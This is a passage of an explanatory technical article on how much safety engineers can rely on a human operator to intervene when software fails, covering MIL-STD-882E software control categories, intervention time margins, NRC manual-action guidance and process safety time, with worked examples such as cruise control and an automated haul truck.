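# Operator Intervention Time and Training in Semi-Autonomous Safety-Critical Systems

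## Relying on a person to stop an accident

Many software-controlled machines that can kill people are safe only if a person notices when the software fails and steps in before anyone gets hurt. Drivers do this for cars that steer themselves on the highway, pilots for autopilots, control-room crews for reactors, and nurses for infusion pumps. An engineer assessing such a machine has to decide how much to rely on that person. The decision depends on how much time there is to act after a failure, how much time the person needs, and whether the person will do the right thing.

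The governing document in US defense work is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. It has development teams rate software by how much control it has over something dangerous. Software is rated "semi-autonomous" if a failure still leaves time for someone or something outside the software to step in. The rating helps determine how much analysis and testing the team must do. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides from the defense-industry association NDIA, and the Air Force was to write a successor if the Department of Defense approved one. But a Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement dated May 1 still refers to MIL-STD-882E.

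According to *System Software Safety*, a chapter of a system-safety handbook, engineers used to keep software out of high-risk operations where they thought human intervention was essential. Computers have since taken over many of those operations, mainly because they work faster than any operator can. But that speed also means a person may be too slow to take back control.

### Hazard, mishap and operator

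In a car with adaptive cruise control, a radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and software uses the measurement to control the throttle and brakes. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unintended event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. If the software loses track of a truck standing in the lane, the car is closing on the truck with nothing set to slow it. That condition is a hazard, and the driver has to intervene before it leads to a mishap, in this case a collision.

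The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four severity classes. A mishap belongs to a class if it meets any one criterion in that class's row.

| Class | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
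| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more workdays | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workday | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

In defense usage, a function is safety-significant if it can contribute to a mishap of any severity, and safety-critical only if the mishap's severity could be classed as catastrophic or critical. Braking for traffic is safety-critical because a highway collision can kill. The software in a heated seat, which might burn someone badly enough that they miss a day of work, is safety-significant but not safety-critical. Usage varies outside defense. NASA, the US space agency, counts software as safety-critical if it contributes to, controls, detects or reports a hazardous condition, and its criteria include no severity threshold.

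The department defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure or incorrect operation "will directly result in" a catastrophic or critical mishap. "Directly" is hard to apply to a machine with a driver, because the cruise control's failure leads to a collision only if the driver fails too. A manufacturer might argue that the function therefore does not meet the definition. That argument is weaker against the department's broader definition of a safety-critical item. This definition covers any hardware or software that could contribute to a hazard of that severity, and anything that engineers might install to mitigate one, so it includes the cruise control however alert the driver is.

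The operator is the person the design relies on to notice a failure and act. Here that is the driver; in other systems it may be a pilot, a control-room crew or a remote supervisor. MIL-STD-882E often uses a wider term, "control entity", but omits it from its list of definitions. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities (2018) wrote a guide for people who buy and build military systems, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E*. It defines a control entity as a human, software logic or firmware logic with command or control authority over a function of an unmanned system. Applied to the car, the term would cover both the driver and a separate emergency-braking computer with its own sensor. The two can't be relied on in the same way, because the computer needs roughly the same fraction of a second every time, while the driver may respond late after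 looking at a phone.

### From the fault to the last useful moment

Suppose the car is traveling at 30 meters per second, about 108 km/h, when the software loses track of the truck. The times below are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, not measurements of real drivers.

| Step | What happens | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The software loses track of the truck, 210 m ahead | 0.0 s |
| First usable sign | At 150 m the car would normally start to slow, and does not | 2.0 s |
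| Noticing | The driver sees that the gap is closing too fast | 2.8 s |
| Diagnosis | The driver realizes that the cruise control is not braking | 3.3 s |
| Decision | The driver settles on braking | 3.5 s |
| Action | The driver's foot presses the pedal | 4.0 s |
| Machine response | The brakes reach full force | 4.3 s |
| Last useful moment | Pressing the pedal any later cannot prevent the collision | 4.7 s |
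| Mishap | The car hits the truck if nobody has braked | 7.0 s |

The car's stopping distance sets the last useful moment. With the brakes slowing it by 7.5 meters per second every second, the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 7.5) = 60 meters to stop. It travels another 9 meters in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes take effect. The driver must therefore press the pedal at least 69 meters from the truck, and the car reaches that point at 4.7 seconds.

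Three quantities follow, and the rest of the subject depends on them:

- Time available runs from the first usable sign to the last moment at which an intervention still works: 4.7 − 2.0 = 2.7 seconds.
- Time required is what the operator takes to notice, diagnose, decide and act: 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 seconds.
- Time margin is the time available minus the time required: 0.7 seconds, so the car stops 21 meters short.

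Even a small negative margin can have serious consequences. If the driver brakes one second too late to avoid the truck, the car hits it at about 21 meters per second, with half its original kinetic energy.

Analysts start the clock at different points. In nuclear fire analysis, Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* counts total time from the initiating event to the point where the action no longer helps. It subtracts the time until the cue arrives and calls the rest the "time window", in which the operator can diagnose and act. The time window corresponds to time available as defined above. In the car, the total is 4.7 seconds. An analyst who compared the driver's 2.0 seconds with that total would find a margin of 2.7 seconds, but the actual margin is 0.7 seconds because the driver cannot use the time before the first sign.

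Estimating the time available and the time required also calls for different kinds of expertise. In NRC (2016), the guidance that the US nuclear regulator's reviewers use to judge manual actions, the time available comes from an analysis of how the plant responds to the event. The time required comes from a human-factors analysis that breaks the job into steps such as acknowledging an alarm, selecting a procedure, checking that a valve is open and starting a pump. Diagnosis and the choice of response count toward the time required, and the analyst must also address communication and walking to the equipment, so engineers who time only the operation of the controls will badly underestimate the total.

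### Why training comes last

An operator is one protection among several, and not one that safety engineers like to lean on. For any hazard that a team finds, MIL-STD-882E lists the possible remedies in order of decreasing effectiveness. Applied to the cruise control, the list runs like this:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design or material. The manufacturer could sell the car without cruise control.
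2. Alter the design so that the mishap becomes less likely or less severe. The system could work only below 50 km/h, where the same brakes stop the car in about 13 meters instead of 60.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as a separate emergency brake.
4. Add warning devices, such as a chime that sounds when the gap closes too fast.
5. Add signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The dealer could teach every buyer to watch for stopped traffic.

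The team moves down the list only where the better remedies are not feasible or do not do enough, within limits of cost, schedule and performance. Because of those limits, many machines depend on the warnings and training at the bottom of the list. An emergency brake works whether or not the driver is paying attention, but a chime works only if somebody hears it and responds, and training works only if somebody remembers it. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a reference page that cites an Air Force handbook from 2000, describes both warnings and training as "susceptible to human error" and lists staff turnover as a further weakness of training. Similarly, a car's next owner gets the emergency brake but not the first owner's training.

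The department writes that signs, procedures, training and protective equipment "should be avoided" as the only remedy for catastrophic and critical hazards. This is advice, so a program can depart from it. The older wording on the AcqNotes page is stricter, though it covers slightly different measures. Under that wording, a program without a specific waiver could not rely solely on warnings, cautions or other written advisories to protect against these hazards.

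A second limit on training is fixed. The department grades the probability of a mishap in six levels, from "frequent" down to "eliminated", and training and warnings cannot move a hazard to "eliminated". At best, training could reduce the probability to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, and a catastrophic hazard at that level still counts as a medium risk.

None of this is new or much disputed. The Department of Defense ranked procedures and training last in an earlier edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882C. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the most recent amendment, from September 2023, as provisions on civilian harm plus minor updates, none of which changes the ranking.

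Even so, people in practice fall back on remedies lower on the list, as some US nuclear plants did with fire protection. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in 1980 with a rule on separating such cables when they share a fire area. Plants could use a three-hour fire barrier, a one-hour barrier with detectors and automatic suppression, or 20 feet of clear space with the same equipment. In the early 1990s doubts arose about the testing of Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that many plants had installed. Inspectors later found that some plants had neither replaced it nor separated the cables. Without the commission's approval, these plants were relying on operators to go out into the plant and work equipment by hand, which in effect replaced the third remedy on the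 list with the fifth. At a meeting in June 2002 an industry representative called the practice widespread.

### Five premises

In a 2007 report, NUREG-1852, the NRC set conditions under which it might still accept manual action by operators in place of fire barriers. Operators must have enough time to act, with a margin for uncertainty. The fire must not disable the equipment they need, including the indicators that show when to act. The plant must have written procedures and enough trained people on shift, and it must periodically demonstrate that they can still do the job.

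These conditions come from one industry and one kind of emergency, but the reasoning behind them carries over to cars, aircraft and weapons. Wherever a design counts on an operator to stop a mishap, it depends on some version of this argument:

1. The failure gives a sign that the operator can perceive.
2. The operator notices it.
3. The time available exceeds the time required.
4. The operator knows the right action.
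5. The action works although the software has failed.

Therefore the operator prevents the mishap.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Premise 1 is false if the software stops detecting the truck in thick fog while the dashboard shows a clear road, because the driver has no sign of the problem. Premise 2 is false if there is a sign but the driver misses it while reading a message. Premise 3 is false if the truck stands just past a bend and the first sign comes at 75 meters, which leaves the driver 0.2 seconds. Premise 4 is false if the driver notices in time but presses the button that switches off the cruise control, and the car coasts into the truck. Premise 5 is false if the driver brakes in time but the pedal sends its signal through the same computer that has just frozen. If any premise is false, there is no longer reason to expect the driver to prevent a collision, although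 the truck may still pull away in time.

The argument can fail even when every premise is true, because a driver who knows they should brake can still hit the accelerator. The NRC's 2016 guidance addresses this separately by requiring applicants to show both that there is enough time and that operators can perform the actions correctly and reliably within it. The NRC's fire report deals with slips partly by allowing enough time for people to recover from a first mistake. On that approach, a correctable slip lengthens the time required, and premise 3 must account for it. A slip that nobody can correct in time is enough to make the conclusion false.

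An argument can be weak even when each of its premises is likely to hold. If each of the five premises held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 77 percent of the time. If each held 99 percent of the time, all five would hold about 95 percent of the time, and the operator would still fail about one time in twenty.

Treating the premises as independent is also optimistic. A tired driver both notices late and reacts slowly. A fire that starts the emergency can disable the instruments that would have revealed it, and the NRC's fire report describes how fire damage to wiring can drive a motorized valve so hard that nobody can then move it by hand. This is why the 2016 guidance lets an applicant count only the alarms, displays, controls and equipment that would still work during the event. Better training cannot make premises 1 and 5 true in such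 a case, because they concern the machine. When an applicant cannot show that manual action would succeed, the guidance is to consider automation, an engineered remedy higher on the list.

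## What a semi-autonomous rating means

Development teams give each software function a rating from 1 to 5 on the Department of Defense's control scale. They rate control because the department considers it impractical to estimate a single software function's chance of failure. Engineers can estimate that chance for a brake hose from the record of similar hoses, but software generally serves one application and has no comparable record.

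Smith (2012) lists the steps in order in *MIL-STD-882E*, a set of conference slides about the standard's software rules. The team starts with a hazard and rates how much control the software has over it. It combines this rating, the software control category, with the severity of the possible mishap to get a "software criticality index", which also runs from 1 to 5. The index sets the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the software must undergo. The team then uses the results to reassess the risk of the hazard.

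### Five degrees of control

The categories range from software that nobody can stop to software that does not affect safety. The car examples are illustrations and do not come from the department.

| Category | What the software does | What else protects people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | No planned way to detect a failure and intervene | Steering in an empty car that nobody is watching |
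| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information that the operator must act on at once | Time for a planned intervention | Cruise control with a driver at the wheel; a light that tells the driver to brake |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | A lane change that waits for the driver's approval and that either of two separate sensors can block |
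| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for the operator's decisions | Avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | A reminder that the car is due for a service |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor reports anything safety-significant | Nothing, because there is no hazard | The music player |

Each software function gets its own rating, so one car can contain software in all five categories. The rating also depends on the system around the software. A cruise-control program in category 2 would move to category 1 if a company installed it in a delivery van with nobody aboard or watching. For a similar reason, the department tells teams to re-evaluate the categories of older software when it becomes part of a larger "system of systems".

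An intervention counts only if someone has planned it. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), known as MIL-STD-882C, reserved the top category for software that left no possibility of intervention. By 2012 the department had added that the detection and intervention must be "predetermined" and safe. A driver who pulls the parking brake in an emergency may stop the car, but the designer cannot use that unplanned action to justify a category 2 rating.

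The department also attaches notes about complexity, which muddle the scale. Its note on category 1 mentions complex software with interacting parallel processors and multiple interfaces. For controlling software in category 2, the note describes moderate complexity with "no parallel processing, or few interfaces". Complexity makes software harder to test, but it doesn't affect whether a driver has time to brake. Under a strict reading, a cruise control that runs on parallel processors could be rated category 1 however much time the driver has. An assessor who treats the notes as descriptions of typical cases would leave it in category 2.

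### Control and display

Cruise control belongs in category 2 because it controls the throttle and brakes, and if it fails, there is time for something outside it to intervene. A warning light that signals the driver to brake controls nothing, but it also belongs in category 2 because it displays a warning that the driver must respond to immediately with a predetermined action.

When cruise control fails, the driver is a backup who can still see the truck ahead and brake, but when a warning light fails, a driver who relies on it loses the prompt to act. The department acknowledges this in its definition, under which a fault or delay in display software will allow the mishap or fail to prevent it.

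It is not certain that a driver counts as the outside protection for cruise control. For controlling software, the department requires time for intervention by "independent safety mechanisms", which suggests devices. A strict assessor might therefore disregard the driver and put a cruise control without a separate emergency brake in category 1. However, in its note on the same definition, the department says that fault detection and annunciation alert the "control entity" to the need for action, and a control entity can be a person. The definition of category 1 also depends on whether a control entity can intervene. Together, these passages favor counting the driver, provided that the driver can stop the car without relying on the software that failed.

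The 1993 edition was more explicit about how weak such protection could be. In it, the Department of Defense described the independent safety systems that back up controlling software in this category as not adequate by themselves. The corresponding note in the 2012 edition refers to other safety systems that "can partially mitigate". A category 2 rating does not mean, in either edition, that the machine has been found safe.

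### A comparison that seems backward

The department's note on display software appears to reverse the two times. According to the note, what the display shows may be urgent, "but the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. In the earlier truck example, the driver has 2.7 seconds available and needs 2.0. To satisfy the note literally, the driver could have at most 2.0 seconds, which is just enough to stop. With any less, the car would hit the truck.

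The simplest explanation is a drafting slip. The word "but" introduces a reassurance that makes sense only if the time required does not exceed the time available. Controlling software in the same category also has to allow time for intervention. Specifying the operator's action in advance would have little point if the operator would always be too late.

The literal reading also leaves useful warnings without a category. A brake warning that gives the driver 2.7 seconds when 2.0 are enough would fail the literal test for category 2. It doesn't fit the other categories either. Category 1 is for software that controls hardware, category 3 requires redundant safeguards, which a simple warning light lacks, and category 4 is for information that does not require the operator to act to avoid a mishap. If the two times in the test are swapped, the warning fits category 2. A warning that comes too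 late then has no obvious category, but this gap matters less. Such a warning protects nobody, so the team can rate whatever software creates the hazard as though the warning did not exist.

The department may still have chosen its words deliberately. "Does not exceed" lets the two times be equal, and an operator with exactly enough time has to act immediately, as the definition requires. Any delay in the display would then cause a mishap, which could be why the department lists delay alongside faults and failures. In its note on category 3, the department also assumes that the safeguards "can respond within any time-critical period", and a reader might infer that those in category 2 sometimes cannot. On this reading, the note is a warning to test the display thoroughly because the operator has no time to spare.

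The literal wording could also make sense if the time available is counted from when the driver discovers the truck by other means after the display fails. The time left by then may well be too short, which would explain why a display failure leads to the mishap. But the department doesn't indicate that it is counting from this later point, and it compares the time available with the time for "adequate" response and hazard control, which sounds like the normal case.

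The history of the wording suggests a mistake but does not prove one. The 1993 edition describes display software in almost the same terms, as showing information that requires immediate operator action, but it does not compare times, so somebody added the comparison later. Smith writes that the 2012 categories use the same definitions as the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), and his slides reproduce the disputed note word for word. If he is right, the wording was already two years old when the department issued the standard, so a typing error in 2012 cannot explain it.

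The handbook describes its categories as a blend of historical definitions, input from legacy systems and lessons learned, suited to modern programs that include unmanned systems. It explains at length how the categories help managers allocate money and staff, but gives no reason why the time available should not exceed the time required. If the writers had meant to reverse the usual test, they would probably have explained why.

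A cautious assessor should therefore require a positive time margin before putting a display in category 2. The literal reading is less cautious because it lets a team assign category 2, which is for hazards that somebody can still stop, to a display whose warning comes too late.

The department has amended the standard once since the note appeared and seems not to have corrected the note. Hales lists the edits in that amendment, Change 1 of September 2023. They include the provisions on civilian harm, a distribution statement, updated references, contractually binding language in one paragraph and a clearer layout in another. None of the listed edits changes the software control categories. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalog entry, shows Change 1 as the active and latest edition.

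A Revision F could go further, but progress has been slow. The department first looked for a non-government standard to replace MIL-STD-882E, as federal policy favors. Its working group identified 31 candidates and judged only one viable enough for a full evaluation. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because its guidance on analyzing hardware, software and people together was insufficient. A review of MIL-STD-882E itself then produced the list of 62 gaps. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that six meetings to discuss the gaps were scheduled for August to October 2024. They described Revision F, which still needed approval, as an incremental update to be followed by a Revision G. They did not say what the gaps were, so the disputed note may or may not be among them.

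### What the rating is worth to a designer

To find the criticality index, the team looks up the category and the severity of the mishap in a matrix:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
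| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A lower index means more work. At index 1, the team must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires none of this work.

The rows for autonomous (category 1) and semi-autonomous (category 2) software have the same index for catastrophic, marginal and negligible mishaps. If the worst mishap is critical, the index is 1 for autonomous software and 2 for semi-autonomous software.

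The "critical" category is also narrow, because any mishap that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. A powered loading arm that could crush a technician's hand, a permanent partial disability, but not kill anyone would be in this category. If nobody could stop the arm in time, its software would have index 1. With an independent stop button and enough time to press it, the index would be 2, and the team could skip the code analysis. A cruise control mishap can kill someone, so the software's index is 1 whether or not the driver has time to brake.

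How much work the loading-arm team would save depends on the program. The Department of Defense's 2010 handbook gives an example with three levels of rigor. At the middle level, engineers do a high-level review of the code against coding standards and stress-test the software. The top level adds detailed code inspections, tests that come close to exercising every branch of the code, and tests in which engineers inject faults. These levels do not exactly match the standard's index, but they show that the extra work at the top can be substantial.

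A team can also skip required tasks. If it skips index 1 tasks, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as "high", and the program manager must decide whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk. At index 2, the label is "serious". The semi-autonomous rating therefore also lowers the label from "high" to "serious", but again only for critical mishaps.

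Semi-autonomous software had a slightly larger nominal advantage in the 1993 matrix, where moving from the top category to the next also changed the index for marginal mishaps from 3 to 4. But the Department of Defense suggested the same treatment for both indexes, so the change made little practical difference. The 1993 matrix was also only an example in a guidance appendix, while the 2012 edition's matrix is mandatory unless a program gets formal approval for an alternative.

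So a designer can't reduce the testing required for a lethal function by showing that an operator can step in. One way to reduce it is to reach category 3, where the index for a catastrophic mishap is 2. A faster operator isn't enough for this, because controlling software qualifies only if somebody or something else must complete each command and every hazardous condition has redundant, independent safeguards. Another way is to make the mishap less severe. If engineers could make the machine so slow or light that it could no longer kill, the worst mishap might be critical rather than catastrophic, and the semi-autonomous rating would then reduce the required testing.

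The Department of Defense recommended this kind of redesign in 2010. It considered the index most valuable while engineers are still assigning functions to parts of the system, when they can reduce the software's autonomy, separate the dangerous functions from the rest and keep those functions few and simple. Some programs instead tried to define software as safety-critical only if its failure alone would cause the mishap. The department advised against this, and joint review boards often rejected it, because a function with a backup inside one system may have none in a larger network of systems.

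Adding a stop button to a machine that could kill someone does not change the software's criticality index, but it can lower the risk of the hazard, which is assessed separately. The index measures how much work the software needs, while the risk depends on the severity and probability of the mishap. A stop button that works makes the mishap less likely. If it moved a catastrophic mishap from "occasional" to "remote", for instance, the risk would fall from high to serious, though the team would still have to analyze the code.

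### Other meanings of the word

US weapons policy defines "semi-autonomous" by who picks the targets. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. A "fire and forget" missile can therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person chose its target before launch. If nothing can stop or divert the missile after launch, MIL-STD-882E would put its guidance software in category 1.

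For cars, "semi-autonomous" often refers to Levels 2 and 3 of J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International, although SAE discourages calling driving systems "autonomous". At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and must step in whenever necessary, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The user may look away but must take over when the system signals, with about ten seconds' notice under one international regulation.

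The levels describe how the designer divides the work, not whether the person has enough time to do their share. Level 2 is also an imperfect match for category 2. A Level 2 car may miss a stopped truck without alerting the driver, whereas the Department of Defense's note on controlling software assumes that the system detects and announces its own faults. The Level 3 takeover request is closer to that assumption.

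The ship-autonomy scheme of the Norwegian researcher Ørnulf Jan Rødseth and colleagues comes closest to addressing time. They compare the deadline by which the operator must respond with the operator's maximum response time. If the deadline is later, the operator can do something else until an alarm sounds, but if it is earlier, the design cannot depend on calling the operator back. This comparison shows whether the time margin is positive in the worst case, and it places the two times in the order that the disputed American note probably intended.

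An imaginary armed truck shows how far the four schemes can diverge. It drives itself along a road on a test range, while an operator sits in a trailer some distance away with a video feed and an independent emergency stop. When the driving software fails, the truck detects the fault and sounds an alarm, and the operator then has 8 seconds to press the stop. An operator watching the video needs at most 4 seconds, while one doing paperwork needs up to 12. The ship researchers' comparison and the SAE levels can both describe the truck's driving, although neither was meant for armed trucks.

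| Arrangement | Driving software under MIL-STD-882E | Directive 3000.09 | SAE level | Deadline against slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watches the road and picks every target | Category 2 | Semi-autonomous | 2 | 8 s against 4 s: in time |
| Operator does paperwork until an alarm sounds, and picks every target | Category 1 | Semi-autonomous | 3 | 8 s against 12 s: too late |
| Operator watches the road; truck picks its own targets | Category 2 | Autonomous | 2 | 8 s against 4 s: in time |

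If the operator is allowed to do paperwork while the truck drives, the SAE level rises and the driving software changes from semi-autonomous to autonomous under MIL-STD-882E, but the truck is still a semi-autonomous weapon. It would become an autonomous weapon if it were allowed to pick its own targets, which would not change the SAE level or the driving software's MIL-STD-882E category.

The gun's software needs its own rating. If the truck picks a target and fires 2 seconds after announcing it, even a watchful operator can't stop the shot in time, and the software is in category 1. If the truck waits 10 seconds, the operator can cancel the shot, and the software could qualify as semi-autonomous under MIL-STD-882E, although the truck would still be an autonomous weapon under the directive.

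The truck could kill someone by running off the road, so its driving software has index 1 in all three arrangements. The team must do the same analysis and testing whether the operator reaches the stop button with 4 seconds to spare or 4 seconds too late.

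## How much time there is before it is too late

The time available to an operator depends on how close the danger is, how fast it is approaching, and how long the machine takes to respond once someone acts. In an example with invented numbers, an automated haul truck is carrying ore along a mine road at 10 meters per second, with its wheels 3 meters from a drop. A software fault turns it slightly less than three degrees off course, so it drifts toward the edge at 0.5 meters per second. The operator, who supervises several trucks from a control room, learns of the drift only when an alarm sounds 1 second later. Once the operator sends a correction, the truck takes 1.5 seconds to steer out of the drift.

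| Event | Clock | Distance to the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Fault: the truck starts to drift | 0.0 s | 3.0 m |
| First usable sign: the alarm sounds | 1.0 s | 2.5 m |
| Last useful moment to send a steering correction | 4.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Mishap: the truck goes over | 6.0 s | 0 m |

Time available = distance to the edge ÷ drift speed − alarm delay − recovery time

For the truck, that is 3 ÷ 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 3.5 seconds.

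If the truck travels at half speed with the same steering error, it drifts at 0.25 meters per second and takes 12 seconds to reach the edge. The alarm and the recovery still take 2.5 seconds, which leaves the operator 9.5 seconds. Halving the speed nearly triples the time available because these two delays stay the same. At a drift of 1.2 meters per second, the truck reaches the edge in 2.5 seconds, so the delays leave the operator no time.

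The formula treats the drift speed as constant, so it can underestimate or overestimate the time available. If the drift slowed evenly during the recovery, the truck would drift only half as far in those 1.5 seconds, and the operator would gain 0.75 seconds. But if the fault kept turning the wheels, the drift would speed up. At a sideways acceleration of 1 meter per second squared, the truck would cover the 3 meters in about 2.4 seconds, too soon for any operator to save it.

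### When the clock starts and stops

Measuring the available time from the fault instead of from the first usable sign adds only a second for the haul truck, but can add far more when a fault lies dormant. A gauge on a fuel tank might stick months before anyone overfills the tank, but the operator would not have months to respond. A sign is usable only if the designer can count on the operator to perceive and recognize it.

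The first such sign is often an alarm, but a driver in the truck's cab might see the edge getting closer before the alarm sounds. The designer could then start measuring the available time sooner, but would need evidence that drivers recognize such a small steering error that early.

The time available ends at the last moment when intervening can still work, which depends on the action the operator takes. An operator who brakes instead of steering has less time. If the brakes slow the truck by 2.5 meters per second every second, it needs 20 meters to stop and drifts another meter sideways while stopping. The operator must therefore brake by 4.0 seconds, which leaves 3.0 seconds after the alarm, compared with 3.5 for steering.

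Any such figure also depends on assumptions about the worst case. *The Importance of Time*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes an uncaged robot that must stop before an approaching person can reach it. The calculation uses the robot's top speed, its braking time and a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second. At that speed, a person 2 meters away arrives in 1.25 seconds, and someone running arrives sooner. The post also recommends a margin for brakes that weaken with wear, so a time that was correct for a new machine may be too long for an old one.

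### Process safety time

Chemical plants and refineries use a similar quantity called process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, gives the definition from the international standard IEC 61508. It is the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, assuming that the safety function does nothing. This definition suits automatic protection, since the device must detect the failure as well as respond to it. For an operator, it includes time before the first sign of the failure and time when it is too late to prevent the event.

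Engineers do not always apply the definition as written. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote a definition that starts at the failure, but their formula starts at the alarm:

Process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

The haul truck shows how much the choice matters.

| Measure | Starts at | Stops at | Haul truck |
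|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety time, standard definition | Fault | Mishap | 6.0 s |
| Process safety time, Akintoye and Harrow's formula | Alarm | Mishap | 5.0 s |
| Time available | First usable sign | Last useful moment | 3.5 s |

An operator who needs 4 seconds would appear to be fast enough by either version of process safety time, but would lose the truck.

EEMUA's *Alarm Response Time* defines "alarm response time" as the delay between the process becoming abnormal and the alarm starting. For the haul truck, it is 1 second. This term, too, is easy to misread, because it sounds like the time a person takes to respond to an alarm.

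In January 2025 a member of the committee for IEC 61511, the process industries' standard for automatic protection, said on a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis (2025) that people often use "process safety time" wrongly. The committee was defining a new term, "maximum equipment response time", because the old one only partly helped in deciding how fast equipment must act.

Akintoye and Harrow applied their formula to a plant that makes para-xylene, an ingredient of plastics. One of its compressors normally discharges gas at 62 °C. The alarm sounds at 80 °C, and the design limit is 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 4 °C a minute, a rate chosen for easy arithmetic, the formula would give (120 − 80) ÷ 4 = 10 minutes. Setting the alarm at 70 °C would add two and a half minutes but cause more false alarms.

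The engineers used the design limit because they could not be sure at what point the equipment would fail. They then checked their estimates in a simulation, since temperatures and pressures rarely change at a steady rate. Besides the hot compressor, they simulated rising pressure and falling liquid level in a distillation column. In all three cases, the process safety time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends as the minimum for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection in any of them.

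Designers can also use up some of the time by delaying an automatic shutdown, which can prevent a brief upset from stopping the plant. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes a steam system that, when it overheats, reaches the automatic shutdown's trip point after 44 seconds and its 280 °C limit after 6 minutes 56 seconds. The designers chose to wait 5 minutes after the trip point before shutting down, which leaves 1 minute 12 seconds for the shutdown to work.

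### From seconds to most of an hour

The same calculation works wherever something is running out, such as road, altitude or cooling water. Apart from the steam system, the cases below use invented round numbers and assume that the operator gets a clear sign as soon as the failure begins. They illustrate the method and are not limits for real equipment.

| System | What happens | Calculation | Time available |
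|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | It dives at 100 m/s from 3,000 m and needs 1,200 m to pull out | (3,000 − 1,200) ÷ 100 | 18 s |
| Ship | It heads for a shoal 2,400 m away at 8 m/s and needs 800 m to turn away | (2,400 − 800) ÷ 8 | 3 min 20 s |
| Steam system (PTQ) | It passes the trip point at 44 s and reaches its limit at 6 min 56 s | 6 min 56 s − 44 s | 6 min 12 s, minus the time the shutdown takes |
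| Infusion pump | It delivers 2 mg too much of a drug each minute, and an excess of 20 mg is dangerous | 20 ÷ 2 | 10 min |
| Reactor after shutdown | 30,000 kg of water above the fuel boils off at 10 kg/s, and a backup pump takes 5 min to start | 30,000 ÷ 10 = 50 min; 50 − 5 | 45 min |

The time available varies within each type of system, so pilots don't always have seconds and reactor crews don't always have most of an hour. If the same airliner started its dive at 10,000 meters, the crew would have 88 seconds, and at 1,000 meters they would have none. The ship's crew would be too late if the shoal were 700 meters away. A reactor's power can surge faster than any crew could respond, so reactors have automatic shutdown systems.

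The haul truck's time changes with the road and the weather, even though the software and the fault stay the same.

| State of the truck | Calculation | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 3 m from the edge | 6 − 1 − 1.5 | 3.5 s |
| Half speed, 3 m from the edge | 12 − 1 − 1.5 | 9.5 s |
| Full speed on a wet road, where recovery takes 3 s | 6 − 1 − 3 | 2.0 s |
| Full speed on a narrow road, 2 m from the edge | 4 − 1 − 1.5 | 1.5 s |

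An average of these times would be useless for a safety decision, because an operator who needs 3 seconds would save the truck only in the first two states. The mine could design for a narrow, wet road, or have the truck slow down automatically when the road narrows or gets wet.

Cars that assist the driver have the same problem on ordinary streets. The *Briefing* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, argues that drivers at roundabouts, junctions and pedestrian crossings have little or no chance to override the car unless they react very quickly and already have a foot on the brake. The council is arguing against looser rules and gives no measured times, but a simple calculation supports its point. A car traveling at 10 meters per second reaches a crossing 10 meters away in 1 second, and the driver must react early enough to leave room for braking.

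### Ten seconds by regulation

A regulator can require a machine to give its operator a minimum time to intervene. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), does this for cars that stay in their lane and control their speed without the driver's help. The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

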